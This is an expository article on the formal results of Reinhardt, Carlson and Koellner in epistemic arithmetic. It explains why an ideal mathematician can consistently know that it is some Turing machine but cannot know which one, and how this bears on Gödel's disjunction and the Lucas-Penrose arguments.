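# Knowing that one is a machine: the formal results of Reinhardt, Carlson and Koellner

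## The question and the formal language in which it is asked

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, show that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. Philosophers and mathematicians have long argued over whether the theorems also show that no computer could match the human mind in mathematics. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that they do, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made the case again in books published in 1989 and 1994. Almost every logician who has written on these arguments rejects them.

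William Reinhardt, and after him Timothy Carlson and Peter Koellner, took a different approach to the dispute. They wrote down as axioms what the two sides seemed to assume about knowledge, truth and machines, and then asked what follows from those axioms. Stewart Shapiro arrived at much the same formal language for another purpose. The axioms allow an ideal mathematician to know that it is some machine, but they rule out its knowing which machine it is.

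### Machines, formal systems and incompleteness

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite list of instructions one step at a time, with as much time and memory as it needs. Church's thesis holds that if a person could calculate something by routine steps, without insight, then some Turing machine can calculate it too. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten remark in *Human-Effective Computability* that most people in the field now accept that Turing's analysis established this thesis.

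Since a program is a finite text, one can number all the programs. W_e is the set of numbers that machine number e lists if it runs forever. Every number in W_e eventually appears on the list, but because the list may never end and need not be in order, nobody can tell merely by waiting that a number will never appear. Sentences can have code numbers too, so W_e can also be treated as a set of sentences.

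A formal system consists of axioms and rules so explicit that a machine can check every step of a proof. The standard one for the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A machine can run through all possible proofs in a formal system and list its theorems. Asking whether some machine lists everything the mind can prove is therefore the same as asking whether some formal system captures everything the mind can prove.

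By Gödel's first theorem, in the stronger form due to J. Barkley Rosser, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. By the second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. For example, PA, if consistent, cannot prove Con(PA), the sentence stating that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms.

Stronger formal systems can prove sentences that weaker ones cannot. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes the hierarchy Gödel had in mind: second-order arithmetic proves the consistency of PA but not its own, third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on up into set theory. Mathematicians may therefore be able to prove a sentence that a particular system cannot. An absolutely undecidable sentence would be one that nobody could settle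 by any proof at all, and the incompleteness theorems do not by themselves produce one.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture in December 1951, Gödel concluded from his theorems that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. A Diophantine problem is to determine whether a given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. He allowed that both might be true. This conclusion is known as Gödel's disjunction, and he called it a "mathematically established fact".

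Gödel did not claim to have established either half on its own. He was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical question is absolutely unsolvable. *Kurt Gödel and the Logic of Concepts* (2024) traces his optimism to Kant: a mind able to pose questions it could never answer would be "fatally irrational". Gödel kept this philosophical conviction separate from what he thought he could prove. The lecture leaves open the possibility that some machine produces exactly the mathematics people can prove, though people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. Later, he told the logician Hao Wang that a solution to the paradoxes of self-applicable concepts, such as truth, would yield a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. He did not think anyone had such a solution yet.

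Gödel also held that each half of the disjunction was evidence against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, then the brain, which appears to be a finite machine, cannot account for the mind. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics cannot be a human invention, because a creator would know everything about its creation. These claims need philosophical premises that do not follow from the theorems.

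### What it would mean to mechanize the mind

The phrase "the mind can be mechanized" has a narrow sense in this literature. Koellner uses it as shorthand for the claim that the mathematical outputs of an idealized human mind coincide with those of some Turing machine. The claim does not cover creativity, moral judgement or falling in love. It also does not concern how the mind gets its results, so a machine that reached the same theorems by a different route would count as a match. Koellner denies that this is an adequate account of what mechanizing a mind would be.

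The idealized mind is a mathematician who never runs short of time, memory or attention. Logicians in this field call a statement absolutely provable if this mathematician could prove it by any means, and they write Kφ for "φ is absolutely provable" or "φ is known". The means are meant to be open-ended. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten stress that mathematicians sometimes adopt a new axiom, as perhaps happened with the axiom of choice in the early twentieth century, and a fixed formal system does not allow for that.

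K enters the language as a new primitive symbol governed by axioms. Defining it as provability in some very strong formal system would beg the question and also give K the wrong logic. Gödel noticed early on that an informal notion of provability obeys the laws of the modal logic S4, one of which is that whatever is provable is true. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) points out that provability in a formal system does not behave this way, because of the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA could prove, for every sentence φ, that if PA proves φ then φ. Take φ to be 0 = 1. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, PA could prove that it does not prove 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. An ideal mathematician, however, presumably does know that its proofs lead only to truths.

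### Epistemic arithmetic

The resulting system is epistemic arithmetic, or EA. Its language is that of PA plus the rule that if φ is a formula, so is Kφ. K may occur anywhere, including inside another K, and Kφ(x) holds of a number n when the knower knows φ of that number. The language can therefore express things that plain arithmetic cannot. Reinhardt (1985), in *The Consistency of a Variant of Church's Thesis with an Axiomatic Theory*, gives the example ¬Kσ ∧ ¬K¬σ, which means that σ is absolutely undecidable.

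The axioms, roughly as Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, lays them out, are these:

1. Kφ, whenever φ is a truth of pure logic.
2. K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). Knowledge is closed under modus ponens, the step from "φ" and "if φ then ψ" to "ψ".
3. Kφ → φ. Whatever is known is true. The name for this is factivity.
4. Kφ → KKφ. If the knower knows something, it knows that it knows it.
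5. The axioms of PA, with induction for every formula of the language, including formulas that contain K.
6. Kφ, whenever φ is one of the axioms above.

The fifth group extends induction to statements about knowledge. If the knower knows that 0 has some property, and if knowing that n has it always implies knowing that n + 1 has it, then the knower knows of each number that it has the property.

With axiom 6, the knower knows everything EA proves. Suppose EA proves φ. The proof uses finitely many axioms, so "if these axioms, then φ" is a truth of logic, and the knower knows it by axiom 1. The knower also knows each of the axioms used, either by axiom 6 or, where the axiom already begins with K, by axiom 4. Repeated use of axiom 2 then yields Kφ. In particular, the knower knows, for each sentence, that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true. This is called known factivity, K(Kφ → φ),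 and according to Alexander, every proof that a knower cannot identify its own machine uses it in some form.

EA does not include the principle that if the knower knows every instance of φ, it knows the generalization, that is, ∀xKφ(x) → K∀xφ(x). Let F be a consistent formal system. For each number n, the knower can check by calculation that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in F. It does not follow that the knower knows that no number codes such a proof. If the principle were an axiom, the knower would know the consistency of every consistent formal system, which is nearly what the anti-mechanist wants to prove.

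### Adding truth

EA has a limitation of its own. K works like the word "not": it attaches to a sentence and makes a longer one. It does not name a set of sentences, and so EA has no direct way to say "there is a true sentence that the knower cannot know". (Making K a predicate of sentences, under axioms like these, leads to contradiction unless one changes the theory of truth, as Koellner does for Penrose's later argument.)

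The system EAT gets around this by adding a predicate T, for "is true", that follows the logician Alfred Tarski's rules. A negation is true exactly when the sentence it negates is not, a disjunction is true exactly when at least one side is, and so on. Reinhardt adds a clause for knowledge: Kφ is true exactly when the knower knows that φ is true. T applies only to sentences that do not contain T, which rules out the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Induction also covers formulas containing T, and the knower knows the truth axioms as well as the others.

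In EAT, one expresses that sentence number x is absolutely provable by saying that the sentence formed by putting K in front of it is true. This makes it possible to generalize over all sentences, so the claim that there are absolutely undecidable truths can be written as a single formula, as can Gödel's whole disjunction.

### Shapiro's other reason for EA

According to the 1986 paper *Flagg realizability in arithmetic*, Shapiro and Reinhardt introduced EA independently. In 1985, Shapiro was concerned with the split between classical and intuitionistic mathematics. Intuitionists tie truth to proof. For them, "A or B" requires a proof of A or of B, and "there is a number such that" requires a way to find one. They therefore reject the general law that every statement is either true or false. Classical mathematicians accept that law and sometimes find intuitionists hard to follow, because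 the two groups use the same words with different meanings.

With K in the language, the classical mathematician and the intuitionist can both state their claims in it. The classical "A or not A" is unchanged and trivial. The intuitionist's version becomes something like "KA or K¬A", which means that somebody could settle the matter, and a classical mathematician can understand that claim and doubt it. *Constructive Logic and Subjectivism*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, describes the idea as treating intuitionistic statements as abbreviations for statements about mathematical systems and what could be known a priori about them. Shapiro showed that one can translate Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA, into EA so that every theorem of Heyting arithmetic becomes a theorem of EA. Later work showed that the translation is also faithful, meaning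 that EA proves a translated sentence only if Heyting arithmetic proves the original.

Some logicians objected to EA even for this purpose. Horsten (1998), in *In defense of epistemic arithmetic*, answers criticisms by Allen Hazen and Craig Smorynski, and argues in EA's favour that it allows interesting formulations of Church's thesis. Shapiro's use of EA at least shows that nobody designed its axioms just to get a particular answer about minds and machines.

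### Three mechanistic theses

Reinhardt's interest in Church's thesis led him to questions about the mind. He was thinking of Turing's opinion that theorem proving by an idealized human mathematician is essentially mechanical, and he suggested that "Turing's thesis" might be a better name for what he was formulating. He came to distinguish three claims that differ in how much the knower knows about its own mechanical nature.

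| Thesis | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∃e (K = W_e) | Some machine lists exactly what the knower knows. |
| Strong | K∃e (K = W_e) | The knower knows that some machine lists exactly what it knows. |
| Super strong | ∃e K(K = W_e) | There is a particular machine of which the knower knows that it lists exactly what the knower knows. |

The strong and super strong theses differ only in the order of two symbols. Someone who finds a locked safe can know that some combination opens it without knowing of any particular combination, say 31-7-22, that it does. Similarly, under the strong thesis the knower knows that it is some machine but need not know which. Under the super strong thesis, it also knows which machine it is.

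To know which machine it is, the knower must know the machine's number, not just a description of it. Under the strong thesis, the knower can speak of "the machine with the lowest number among those that list exactly what I know", and it knows that some machine fits this description. But it can't work out the number from this description alone, just as someone can't work out a safe's combination from the phrase "the combination that opens this safe".

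The super strong thesis implies the strong one, since anyone who knows that they are a particular machine can infer that they are a machine. The strong thesis implies the weak one because knowledge is factive, meaning that whatever is known is true. The converse implications do not follow without further argument, so refuting the super strong thesis does not refute the other two. Lucas and Penrose deny the weak thesis. According to Gödel's disjunction, either the weak thesis is false or there are absolutely undecidable truths.

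"K = W_e" is only shorthand so far, because K is not the name of a set. There are two ways to spell it out. One stays within EA and uses a schema, a pattern with one instance for each formula φ(x):

∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

The thesis is that for each property φ, some machine e, which may depend on φ, lists the numbers that the knower knows to have φ. The strong thesis puts K in front of this whole statement, and the super strong thesis puts K just after ∃e. Alexander takes φ(x) to be "the xth Turing machine runs forever". A knower that had its own code could run its own machine, watch for sentences of the form "machine n runs forever", and write down n whenever one appeared. That procedure is itself a program, and the knower could work out its number. A knower that knows its own code therefore knows every instance of the super strong schema, so refuting a single instance is enough to show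 that it cannot know its code.

The other way uses the truth predicate and takes only one sentence. Reinhardt lets φ(x) be "x is the code of a known sentence without the truth predicate", and that instance of the schema by itself asserts that one machine lists all such sentences. From that list one can recover the list for any particular φ(x) that does not mention truth, again by watching for sentences of the right shape. Koellner's version is slightly narrower, since his machine has to list only the known sentences of plain arithmetic, without K in them. The single sentence is easier to connect with talk of "the machine that I am", but the schema does not need a truth predicate, so Alexander can do without one.

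### Does K describe anything?

The first axiom of EA requires the knower to know every truth of logic, which no actual mind does. Koellner observes that most of these truths are too long for anyone to take in, with more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. A critic may say that K therefore describes nothing real, and that we can learn little or nothing about people from theorems about it.

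The comparison with physics may be too favorable, because physicists know how their idealizations depart from reality and what they leave out. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten attribute Turing's success to his finding the right idealizations for routine calculation. But they quote the logician Georg Kreisel as saying that a theory of human proof in general would need an idealization "far removed from our ordinary experience", and that it would then be hard to tell which of several competing idealizations was right.

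The choice can settle the question by itself. Without idealization, the weak thesis is trivially true, because human beings have proved only finitely many theorems and a machine can list any finite set written into its program. The philosopher Timothy Williamson takes the opposite extreme. According to Raatikainen's review of *Gödel's Disjunction*, a 2016 collection edited by Leon Horsten and Philip Welch, Williamson holds that there is no principled place to stop idealizing and that any mathematical truth is provable in principle. In that case K is simply truth, no machine lists it, and there are no absolutely undecidable sentences. The debate needs a notion between these extremes. Shapiro, in the same volume, doubts that any notion of idealized human knowability is sharp and stable enough to support an argument from Gödel's theorems against mechanism.

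Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, argues that it is unclear whose mind "the human mind" refers to. Suppose one mathematician finds a strong axiom of infinity evident and Penrose doubts it. The first then knows an arithmetical truth, the consistency of set theory with that axiom, that Penrose has no apparent way of knowing. A single person's mind also changes with learning and forgetting, so a theorem about Gödel's mind would have to specify the year. In support, Avron cites Koellner's remark in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) that "justification and evidence in mathematics come in degrees". If so, there may be no single boundary between what is provable with certainty and what is not.

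Koellner shares much of this scepticism and says that he doubts the terms of the debate. But he replies that the anti-mechanist needs the idealization, so one may as well grant it in full and see whether it helps. Stronger axioms for K should make it easier to prove that K outstrips every machine, so if EAT yields no such proof, no weaker set of assumptions does either. This argument seems right, and it does not require believing that K describes a real ability.

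However, the reply defends only the negative results. Gödel's disjunction and the refutation of the super strong thesis are theorems that use the axioms for K, and EAT gives a reader who rejects those axioms no reason to accept either one. Avron denies that the disjunction is mathematically established, because it assumes a well-defined totality of what people can prove. The reply also doesn't answer an anti-mechanist who adds principles that EAT lacks.

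## Reinhardt: an ideal knower cannot know which machine it is

Reinhardt refuted the super strong thesis, that the knower knows which machine it is, by finding an instance of its schema that contradicts the axioms of EA. One such refutation is short enough to give in full, and removing one of its assumptions turns it into a proof of Gödel's disjunction.

### A machine that never lists its own number

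Some machines list their own number and others never do. If machine number 7 lists the even numbers, for example, then 7 is not in W_7. Let φ(x) be "x is not in W_x", which means that machine number x never lists its own number. The knower will know this about some machines. Suppose that machine number e lists exactly the numbers x for which the knower knows it, and that the knower knows this about e:

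K∀x(K(x ∉ W_x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

The part after the first K holds for every number, so it holds for e itself. The argument then goes as follows.

1. K(e ∉ W_e) ↔ e ∈ W_e. This is the supposition with e put for x.
2. K(e ∉ W_e) → e ∉ W_e. This is factivity: whatever the knower knows is true.
3. If e were in W_e, then by line 1 the knower would know that e is not in W_e, and by line 2 e would not be in W_e. So e is not in W_e.
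4. The knower can go through the same reasoning. It knows line 1 by supposition, it knows line 2 by known factivity, and it knows the logic that leads from them to line 3. So it knows that e is not in W_e.
5. By line 1 again, e is in W_e. This contradicts line 3.

Nothing in the argument depends on which number e is, so EA refutes this instance, and with it the super strong thesis.

The argument uses known factivity only at line 4. Without it, a knower could know line 1 and know nothing false, yet be unable to derive line 3. Line 3 would then be a truth it doesn't know, which is not a contradiction. Alexander constructed such a machine, which knows its own code and knows only truths, but does not know that it knows only truths. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2018) describes the result as a choice: a machine that knows basic logic and arithmetic, and knows nothing false, can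 know that it is factive or know its own code, but not both.

Gödel seems to have recognized this. In a conversation that Hao Wang recorded and Koellner quotes, he said that if some computer were equivalent to mathematical intuition, either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know that it works correctly.

Known factivity is a strong assumption because it implies that the knower knows it is consistent. The best way to save the super strong thesis would be to challenge this assumption.

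### The disjunction from the same example

Without the outer K, the assumption is only that machine e lists exactly the numbers x for which the knower knows that x is not in W_x. The knower may not know that this assumption is true.

Lines 1 to 3 still hold, so e is not in W_e. Line 4 fails, because the knower may not know line 1. The knower cannot know that e is not in W_e, since by line 1 knowing this would put e in W_e. It cannot know that e is in W_e either, because that is false. The sentence "e is not in W_e" is therefore true and absolutely undecidable.

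The core of Gödel's disjunction is that if some machine lists what the mind can prove, then there is a truth that the mind can neither prove nor refute. The argument also shows that such a truth can concern a single machine and a single number. If it were false, anyone could find that out by running the machine for long enough. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 shows that every sentence of this kind is equivalent to the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions, so the example is also one of Gödel's "absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems".

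EAT can express the whole disjunction as a single sentence, and it proves that sentence. Suppose a machine lists every sentence of arithmetic that the knower knows. A program can then pick out the numbers x for which "x is not in W_x" appears on the list. This program has a number, e, and the argument above applies to it. Koellner credits the theorem that EAT proves the disjunction to Reinhardt's *Epistemic theories and the interpretation of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (1986), and takes it to vindicate, "in some sense at least", Gödel's description of the disjunction as a mathematically established fact.

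The disjunction needs much weaker assumptions than the refutation of the super strong thesis does. The argument uses factivity, but not known factivity or any other assumption about what the knower knows of itself. A critic who rejects known factivity must therefore still accept the disjunction, unless they deny that whatever the mind can prove is true or, like Avron, deny that there is a definite totality of things the mind can prove.

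### Incompleteness theorems for absolute provability

Reinhardt proved counterparts of Gödel's theorems that concern what the knower can know rather than what a formal system can prove. Koellner credits these counterparts and the refutation of the super strong thesis to Reinhardt's *Absolute versions of incompleteness theorems* (1985).

The counterpart of the first theorem concerns a collection F of sentences. Suppose that for each sentence φ, the knower knows that if φ is in F, then φ is true. Then there is a sentence ψ such that the knower knows ψ and knows that ψ is not in F.

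The proof uses Gödel's technique to construct a sentence ψ equivalent to "ψ is not in F". If ψ were in F, it would be true, and so it would not be in F. Therefore ψ is not in F, which means that ψ is true. The knower can follow each of these steps, so it knows both conclusions. Gödel's original theorem shows that a consistent system leaves out some truth. Reinhardt's shows that the knower knows such a truth, provided it also knows that everything in the system is true. F can be any collection defined by a formula of EA, including a formula that contains K, so it need not be a formal system or anything a machine could list.

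This theorem also refutes the super strong thesis. If the knower knew that F contains exactly what it knows, then by known factivity it would know that everything in F is true. It would then know a sentence that is not in F, so F would not contain everything it knows.

For the counterpart of the second theorem, suppose that for each sentence φ, the knower knows that if it knows φ, then φ is in F. Then the knower knows that it cannot know that F is consistent. The reason is easiest to see when F is a formal system. If the knower knew that F is consistent, F would prove its own consistency, since F contains whatever the knower knows. By Gödel's second theorem, F would then be inconsistent, and the knower would know something false.

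Together, the two theorems limit what the knower can say about any formal system. If the knower can vouch for a system, as it can for PA, it knows something the system cannot prove. The knower cannot prove even the consistency of a system if it can see that the system contains everything it knows.

### Why the knower may still be a machine

None of this rules out the weak thesis, that some machine lists exactly what the knower knows. To show that the axioms are consistent with this thesis, one needs an interpretation of K under which the axioms and the thesis are all true.

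An obvious interpretation counts a sentence as known when EA proves it. A machine can list EA's theorems, so the weak thesis would be true. But for factivity to hold, everything EA proves must be true under this interpretation. Checking this would be circular, because factivity is itself one of EA's axioms.

A small change avoids the circle. Let the variables range over the ordinary whole numbers, let the symbols of arithmetic have their usual meanings, and count φ as known when EA proves φ *and* φ is true in the model. This is not circular, because φ is always shorter than Kφ, so one can settle the truth of shorter sentences before longer ones. One can then check the axioms:

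- Factivity holds immediately, because truth is part of the definition of K.
- Knowledge is closed under modus ponens, because provability and truth both are.
- If Kφ is true, then EA proves φ. Whenever EA proves φ it also proves Kφ, so KKφ is true too.
- The axioms of PA hold, including induction for formulas with K, because the model contains only the ordinary whole numbers.
- The knower knows each of these axioms, because EA proves it and it is true.

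All of EA's axioms are therefore true in the model, and so are all its theorems. This means the condition "and φ is true" excludes nothing, so the known sentences are exactly the theorems of EA, which a machine can list. Alexander gives this construction for a somewhat simpler system, in which variables do not reach inside K, and credits it to Carlson, who had streamlined an argument of Shapiro's.

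The knower in this model is a specific machine, but it doesn't know that it is this machine. It knows that it will never know 0 = 1, because EA proves ¬K(0 = 1). But it doesn't know that EA will never prove 0 = 1, because EA is consistent and so cannot prove its own consistency. "What I know" and "what EA proves" describe the same list of sentences, but the knower knows that 0 = 1 is not on the list only under the first description.

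### Reinhardt's own proof

Reinhardt's 1985 paper on a variant of Church's thesis contains an earlier proof that the weak thesis is consistent, and it goes by a different route. The paper's version of the thesis is a schema:

∀n(θ(n) → Kθ(n)) → ∃e∀n(θ(n) ↔ n ∈ W_e)

The schema says that if the knower knows, whenever a number has the property θ, that it does, then some machine lists the numbers with that property. It follows that if the knower can settle whether each number has θ, a program can too, which is why Reinhardt calls the schema a variant of Church's thesis. The weak thesis follows from the schema when θ is a property of the form Kφ. The schema's condition then holds automatically, because when the knower knows something, it also knows that it knows it.

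Reinhardt proved that the schema is consistent with EA, and also with EA plus the axioms for truth. The proof eliminates K by replacing each Kφ, from the innermost outwards, with "φ, and PA together with the axioms for truth proves φ". Reinhardt attributes this interpretation to M. H. Löb. Factivity becomes "if φ, and φ is provable, then φ", which is trivially true. Known factivity adds only that this is provable, which it is. Reinhardt checked the remaining axioms and showed that the translation turns every theorem of EA into a theorem of PA, so if EA were inconsistent, PA would be too. Under the translation, the known sentences are those whose translations a particular formal system proves, so a machine can list them.

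Both proofs combine truth with provability, but they use provability in different systems, so the two knowers know different things. The translation leaves sentences without K unchanged, so EA proves no more pure arithmetic than PA does. The knower in the model above therefore doesn't know that PA is consistent. Reinhardt's knower does, because PA with the axioms for truth proves that every theorem of PA is true. Neither comes close to an ideal mathematician, and a working set theorist would claim to know much more than either. One example is enough for a consistency proof, so the result still shows that the axioms do not refute the weak thesis, but it gives no reason to believe it.

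The same paper mentions a stronger form of the schema, in which the knower knows of a particular machine that it lists the numbers in question. Reinhardt remarks without proof that EA refutes this form, and calls the refutation "essentially the content" of Gödel's first theorem. The argument about e and W_e proves that EA refutes it. Reinhardt also conjectured that the strong thesis is consistent, which Carlson later proved.

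### What Lucas and the early Penrose proved

In 1961 Lucas argued that, given any machine proposed as a model of the mind, we can construct its Gödel sentence. If the machine is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, but a mathematician who understands the construction can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that the mind is not a machine. Penrose argued in much the same way in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

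In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner finds that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments establish only that if the mind knows a system is correct, then the system does not capture everything the mind knows. Gödel had already stated this conditional in 1951, and it is a theorem of EAT. To conclude that *no* system captures the mind, Lucas and Penrose also needed to show that the mind could recognize the correctness of any system that might capture it, which they did not do.

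Koellner illustrates the difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. Georg Kreisel had shown that the hypothesis is equivalent to an arithmetical sentence R, which states that no number has a certain property, one that a finite calculation can check for any given number. The system PA + R is consistent exactly when R is true. If R is false, then some number is a counterexample, PA can verify this by calculation, and PA + R is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA + R is inconsistent, then PA refutes R, and since PA proves only truths, R is false. When Koellner was writing, nobody knew whether R was true, so nobody knew whether PA + R was consistent.

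That example no longer works. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the formal statement and the proof are correct. Mathematicians now know that R is true and that PA + R is consistent.

The argument still holds because Koellner used the hypothesis only as an example, and he had even granted that an ideal mind might be able to settle it. Any other sentence of the same form would work, because PA plus such a sentence is consistent exactly when the sentence is true. Turing's work shows that no algorithm can settle all such sentences, so there will always be more examples.

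Lucas and Penrose need the ideal mind to be able to settle the consistency of every system, and hence every sentence of this form. But "e is not in W_e" has this form, and if some machine lists what the knower knows, the knower cannot settle at least one such sentence. Assuming that the mind can settle them all therefore amounts to assuming that it is not a machine, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

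A defender of Lucas could reply that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be able to vouch for its correctness. That would be a fair demand on someone who claimed to know which machine the mind is, but the weak thesis does not include that claim. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the mind might be a machine without being able to find out which one, and Koellner regards Reinhardt's consistency theorem as making this possibility mathematically precise.

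The theorem also implies that no valid argument from the axioms of EAT can refute the weak thesis, because the thesis is consistent with EAT. (Koellner at one point describes the weak thesis as the first disjunct of Gödel's disjunction, but it is the negation of that disjunct, so proving the disjunct would refute the thesis.) Koellner suspects that people who thought they had a refutation had confused ∃eK with ∃e. They had correctly seen that the mind cannot know of any particular machine that it is that machine, and they took this to mean that the mind is not a machine.

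Koellner hopes that this settles the first generation of arguments. Lucas and Penrose never listed all their assumptions, so he claims only that EAT "would seem" to cover them, though he finds it hard to see what else they could have been relying on. Penrose's second argument, published in 1994, needs more than EAT because it requires a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth.

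## Carlson: an ideal knower can know that it is some machine

Reinhardt showed that EA is consistent with the weak thesis and inconsistent with the super strong one. He conjectured that EA is also consistent with the strong thesis, on which the knower knows that it is some machine but need not know which. He first called this the Post-Turing thesis and later the "strong mechanistic thesis". Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000).

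### What Carlson proved

Carlson worked in EA, which has no truth predicate, so his version of the thesis is a schema. The theory consists of EA together with every sentence of the form

∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

and, for each axiom of the theory, the further axiom that the knower knows it. Alexander (2015), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, calls the schema "mechanicalness".

Besides showing that the theory is consistent, Carlson showed that all its axioms are true when the variables range over the ordinary whole numbers and a sentence counts as known exactly when the theory proves it. The knower in this model is a machine, since a machine can list the theory's theorems. It knows only truths, knows that it knows only truths, and knows that it is some machine. It knows this last fact because the thesis is one of its axioms, so the construction does not show how a mathematician might discover that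 they are a machine.

Koellner states the result for EAT, where the thesis is a single sentence that follows from one instance of the schema. Extending the theorem to EAT therefore requires showing that Carlson's construction still works with the truth axioms added. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* credits the EAT version to Carlson and refers to his paper and Koellner's 2016 technical chapter for the proofs. If EAT is consistent with the strong thesis, no valid argument from EAT can refute even the claim that the mind can know that it is a machine.

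### Where the contradiction stops

Reinhardt's refutation of the super strong thesis used a machine e that lists exactly the numbers x for which the knower knows that x is not in W_x. Under the strong thesis, the knower knows only that such a machine exists, but can still follow most of the argument. Whichever machine it is, it does not list its own number, because otherwise the knower would know something false. So the knower knows that some machine lists exactly those numbers x and does not list its own number.

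To reach a contradiction, the knower would have to know "e is not in W_e" about a particular number e, since only then would machine e have to list e. But EA has no axiom that permits the required step from "I know that some number is like this" to "there is some number that I know to be like this".

The knower can also follow the proof of Gödel's disjunction, so a knower that knows it is a machine knows that there are absolutely undecidable sentences. But it cannot identify the one the proof yields, because knowing that the sentence is an unknown truth would require knowing the sentence.

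### Why the proof is hard

In the model for the weak thesis, a sentence counted as known when EA proved it and it was true. Suppose we use the same definition for EA plus the strong thesis. Factivity is again immediate, but we must now check that some machine lists the numbers known to have a given property. A machine can list a theory's theorems but not all the truths, so it is unclear whether one can list the true theorems. If every theorem were true, listing the theorems would be enough. But we can't assume that, because the theorems follow partly from the axiom we are checking.

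We could instead drop the words "and it was true" and count as known whatever the theory proves, as Carlson's theorem does. The mechanistic axioms are then immediately true, since a machine can list the theorems. Factivity becomes the hard part, because Kφ → φ now means that if the theory proves φ, then φ is true. Even the simplest case, K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, requires the whole theory to be consistent. Checking short sentences before long ones does not help, because the proof of a short sentence may use long axioms.

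Either axiom is easy to satisfy without the other. According to Alexander's *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), Carlson's proof takes so much work because the machine is required to know its own truthfulness.

### Knowledge in stages

Carlson broke the circle by dividing knowledge into stages. He replaced the single operator K with many operators K^α, each read as "known by stage α". The formula K^αφ is allowed only if every stage mentioned in φ comes before α. So at each stage the knower can speak of what it knew earlier, but not of what it knows at that stage.

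The axioms get labels too. Factivity becomes K^αφ → φ, and the axiom Kφ → KKφ becomes K^αφ → K^βK^αφ, where β is later than α. A sentence counts as known by stage α if it follows from the axioms whose labels are all earlier than α. The axiom K^αφ → φ has the label α, so the knower can use it only at later stages.

This lets us check factivity without circular reasoning. Suppose that all the axioms mentioning only stages before α are true. If φ is known by stage α, it follows from those axioms, so φ is true. Hence K^αφ → φ is true, and we can use it at later stages.

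The labels are ordinals, which extend the whole numbers beyond the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω·ω. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so the argument above reaches every stage. Carlson used all the ordinals below ε₀·ω. Here ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and ε₀·ω is the limit of ε₀, ε₀·2, ε₀·3 and so on.

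So far this describes a knower with infinitely many kinds of knowledge, but Reinhardt's conjecture is about a knower with only one kind. To erase the labels, Carlson needed stages that agree with one another, and the multiples of ε₀ do. If φ mentions only stages before ε₀·n, then the knower knows φ by stage ε₀·n exactly when it knows φ by stage ε₀·(n + 1). Carlson called this the collapsing of knowledge.

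Knowledge collapses because proofs are finite. Suppose a proof of φ uses axioms that mention stages from ε₀·n onwards. The proof mentions only finitely many such stages, so one can try to replace each with a stage before ε₀·n, keeping the same order. The axioms follow general patterns, so an axiom relabelled in this way is still an axiom. The result is a proof of φ that mentions only stages before ε₀·n.

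The ordinals must be so large because the labelled theory needs axioms stating that certain stages agree. Much smaller ordinals would be enough if only the order of the stages mattered. Suppose the knower derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and φ contains more layers of K than ψ does. Kψ then carries the late label that φ required, but it may carry an earlier label elsewhere in the same proof. The theory needs an axiom equating these two versions of Kψ, and the relabelling must turn each such axiom into another axiom of the theory.

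Carlson had already studied a suitable relation between ordinals in a 1999 paper, and Alexander (2020) sets out the details in *Self-referential theories*. Roughly, α stands in this relation to a larger ordinal β if every finite pattern of ordinals between α and β also occurs below α. A pattern records the order of its members and which of them stand in the relation to which, so one defines the relation for smaller ordinals first. Each positive multiple of ε₀ stands in the relation to all later multiples, so suitable ordinals are always available for relabelling the proof.

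If a sentence uses only these multiples as labels, erasing the labels does not change whether it is true. Every axiom of EA with the strong thesis comes from a true labelled axiom of this kind, so it is also true.

Carlson returned to the subject in *Collapsing Knowledge and Epistemic Church's Thesis*, a chapter of the 2016 collection *Gödel's Disjunction*. The chapter also discusses a version of Church's thesis stated in terms of knowledge.

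### A more elementary proof of a weaker result

*Fast-collapsing theories* proves a weaker form of Reinhardt's conjecture, using stages only up to ω·ω and none of the 1999 results. To do this, Alexander assumes less about the knower. Its knowledge is still closed under modus ponens, but it need not know this for inferences from φ and φ → ψ to ψ where φ contains more layers of K than ψ. Alexander also drops the axiom Kφ → KKφ and adds a technical axiom about truths of logic with particular numbers substituted for their variables.

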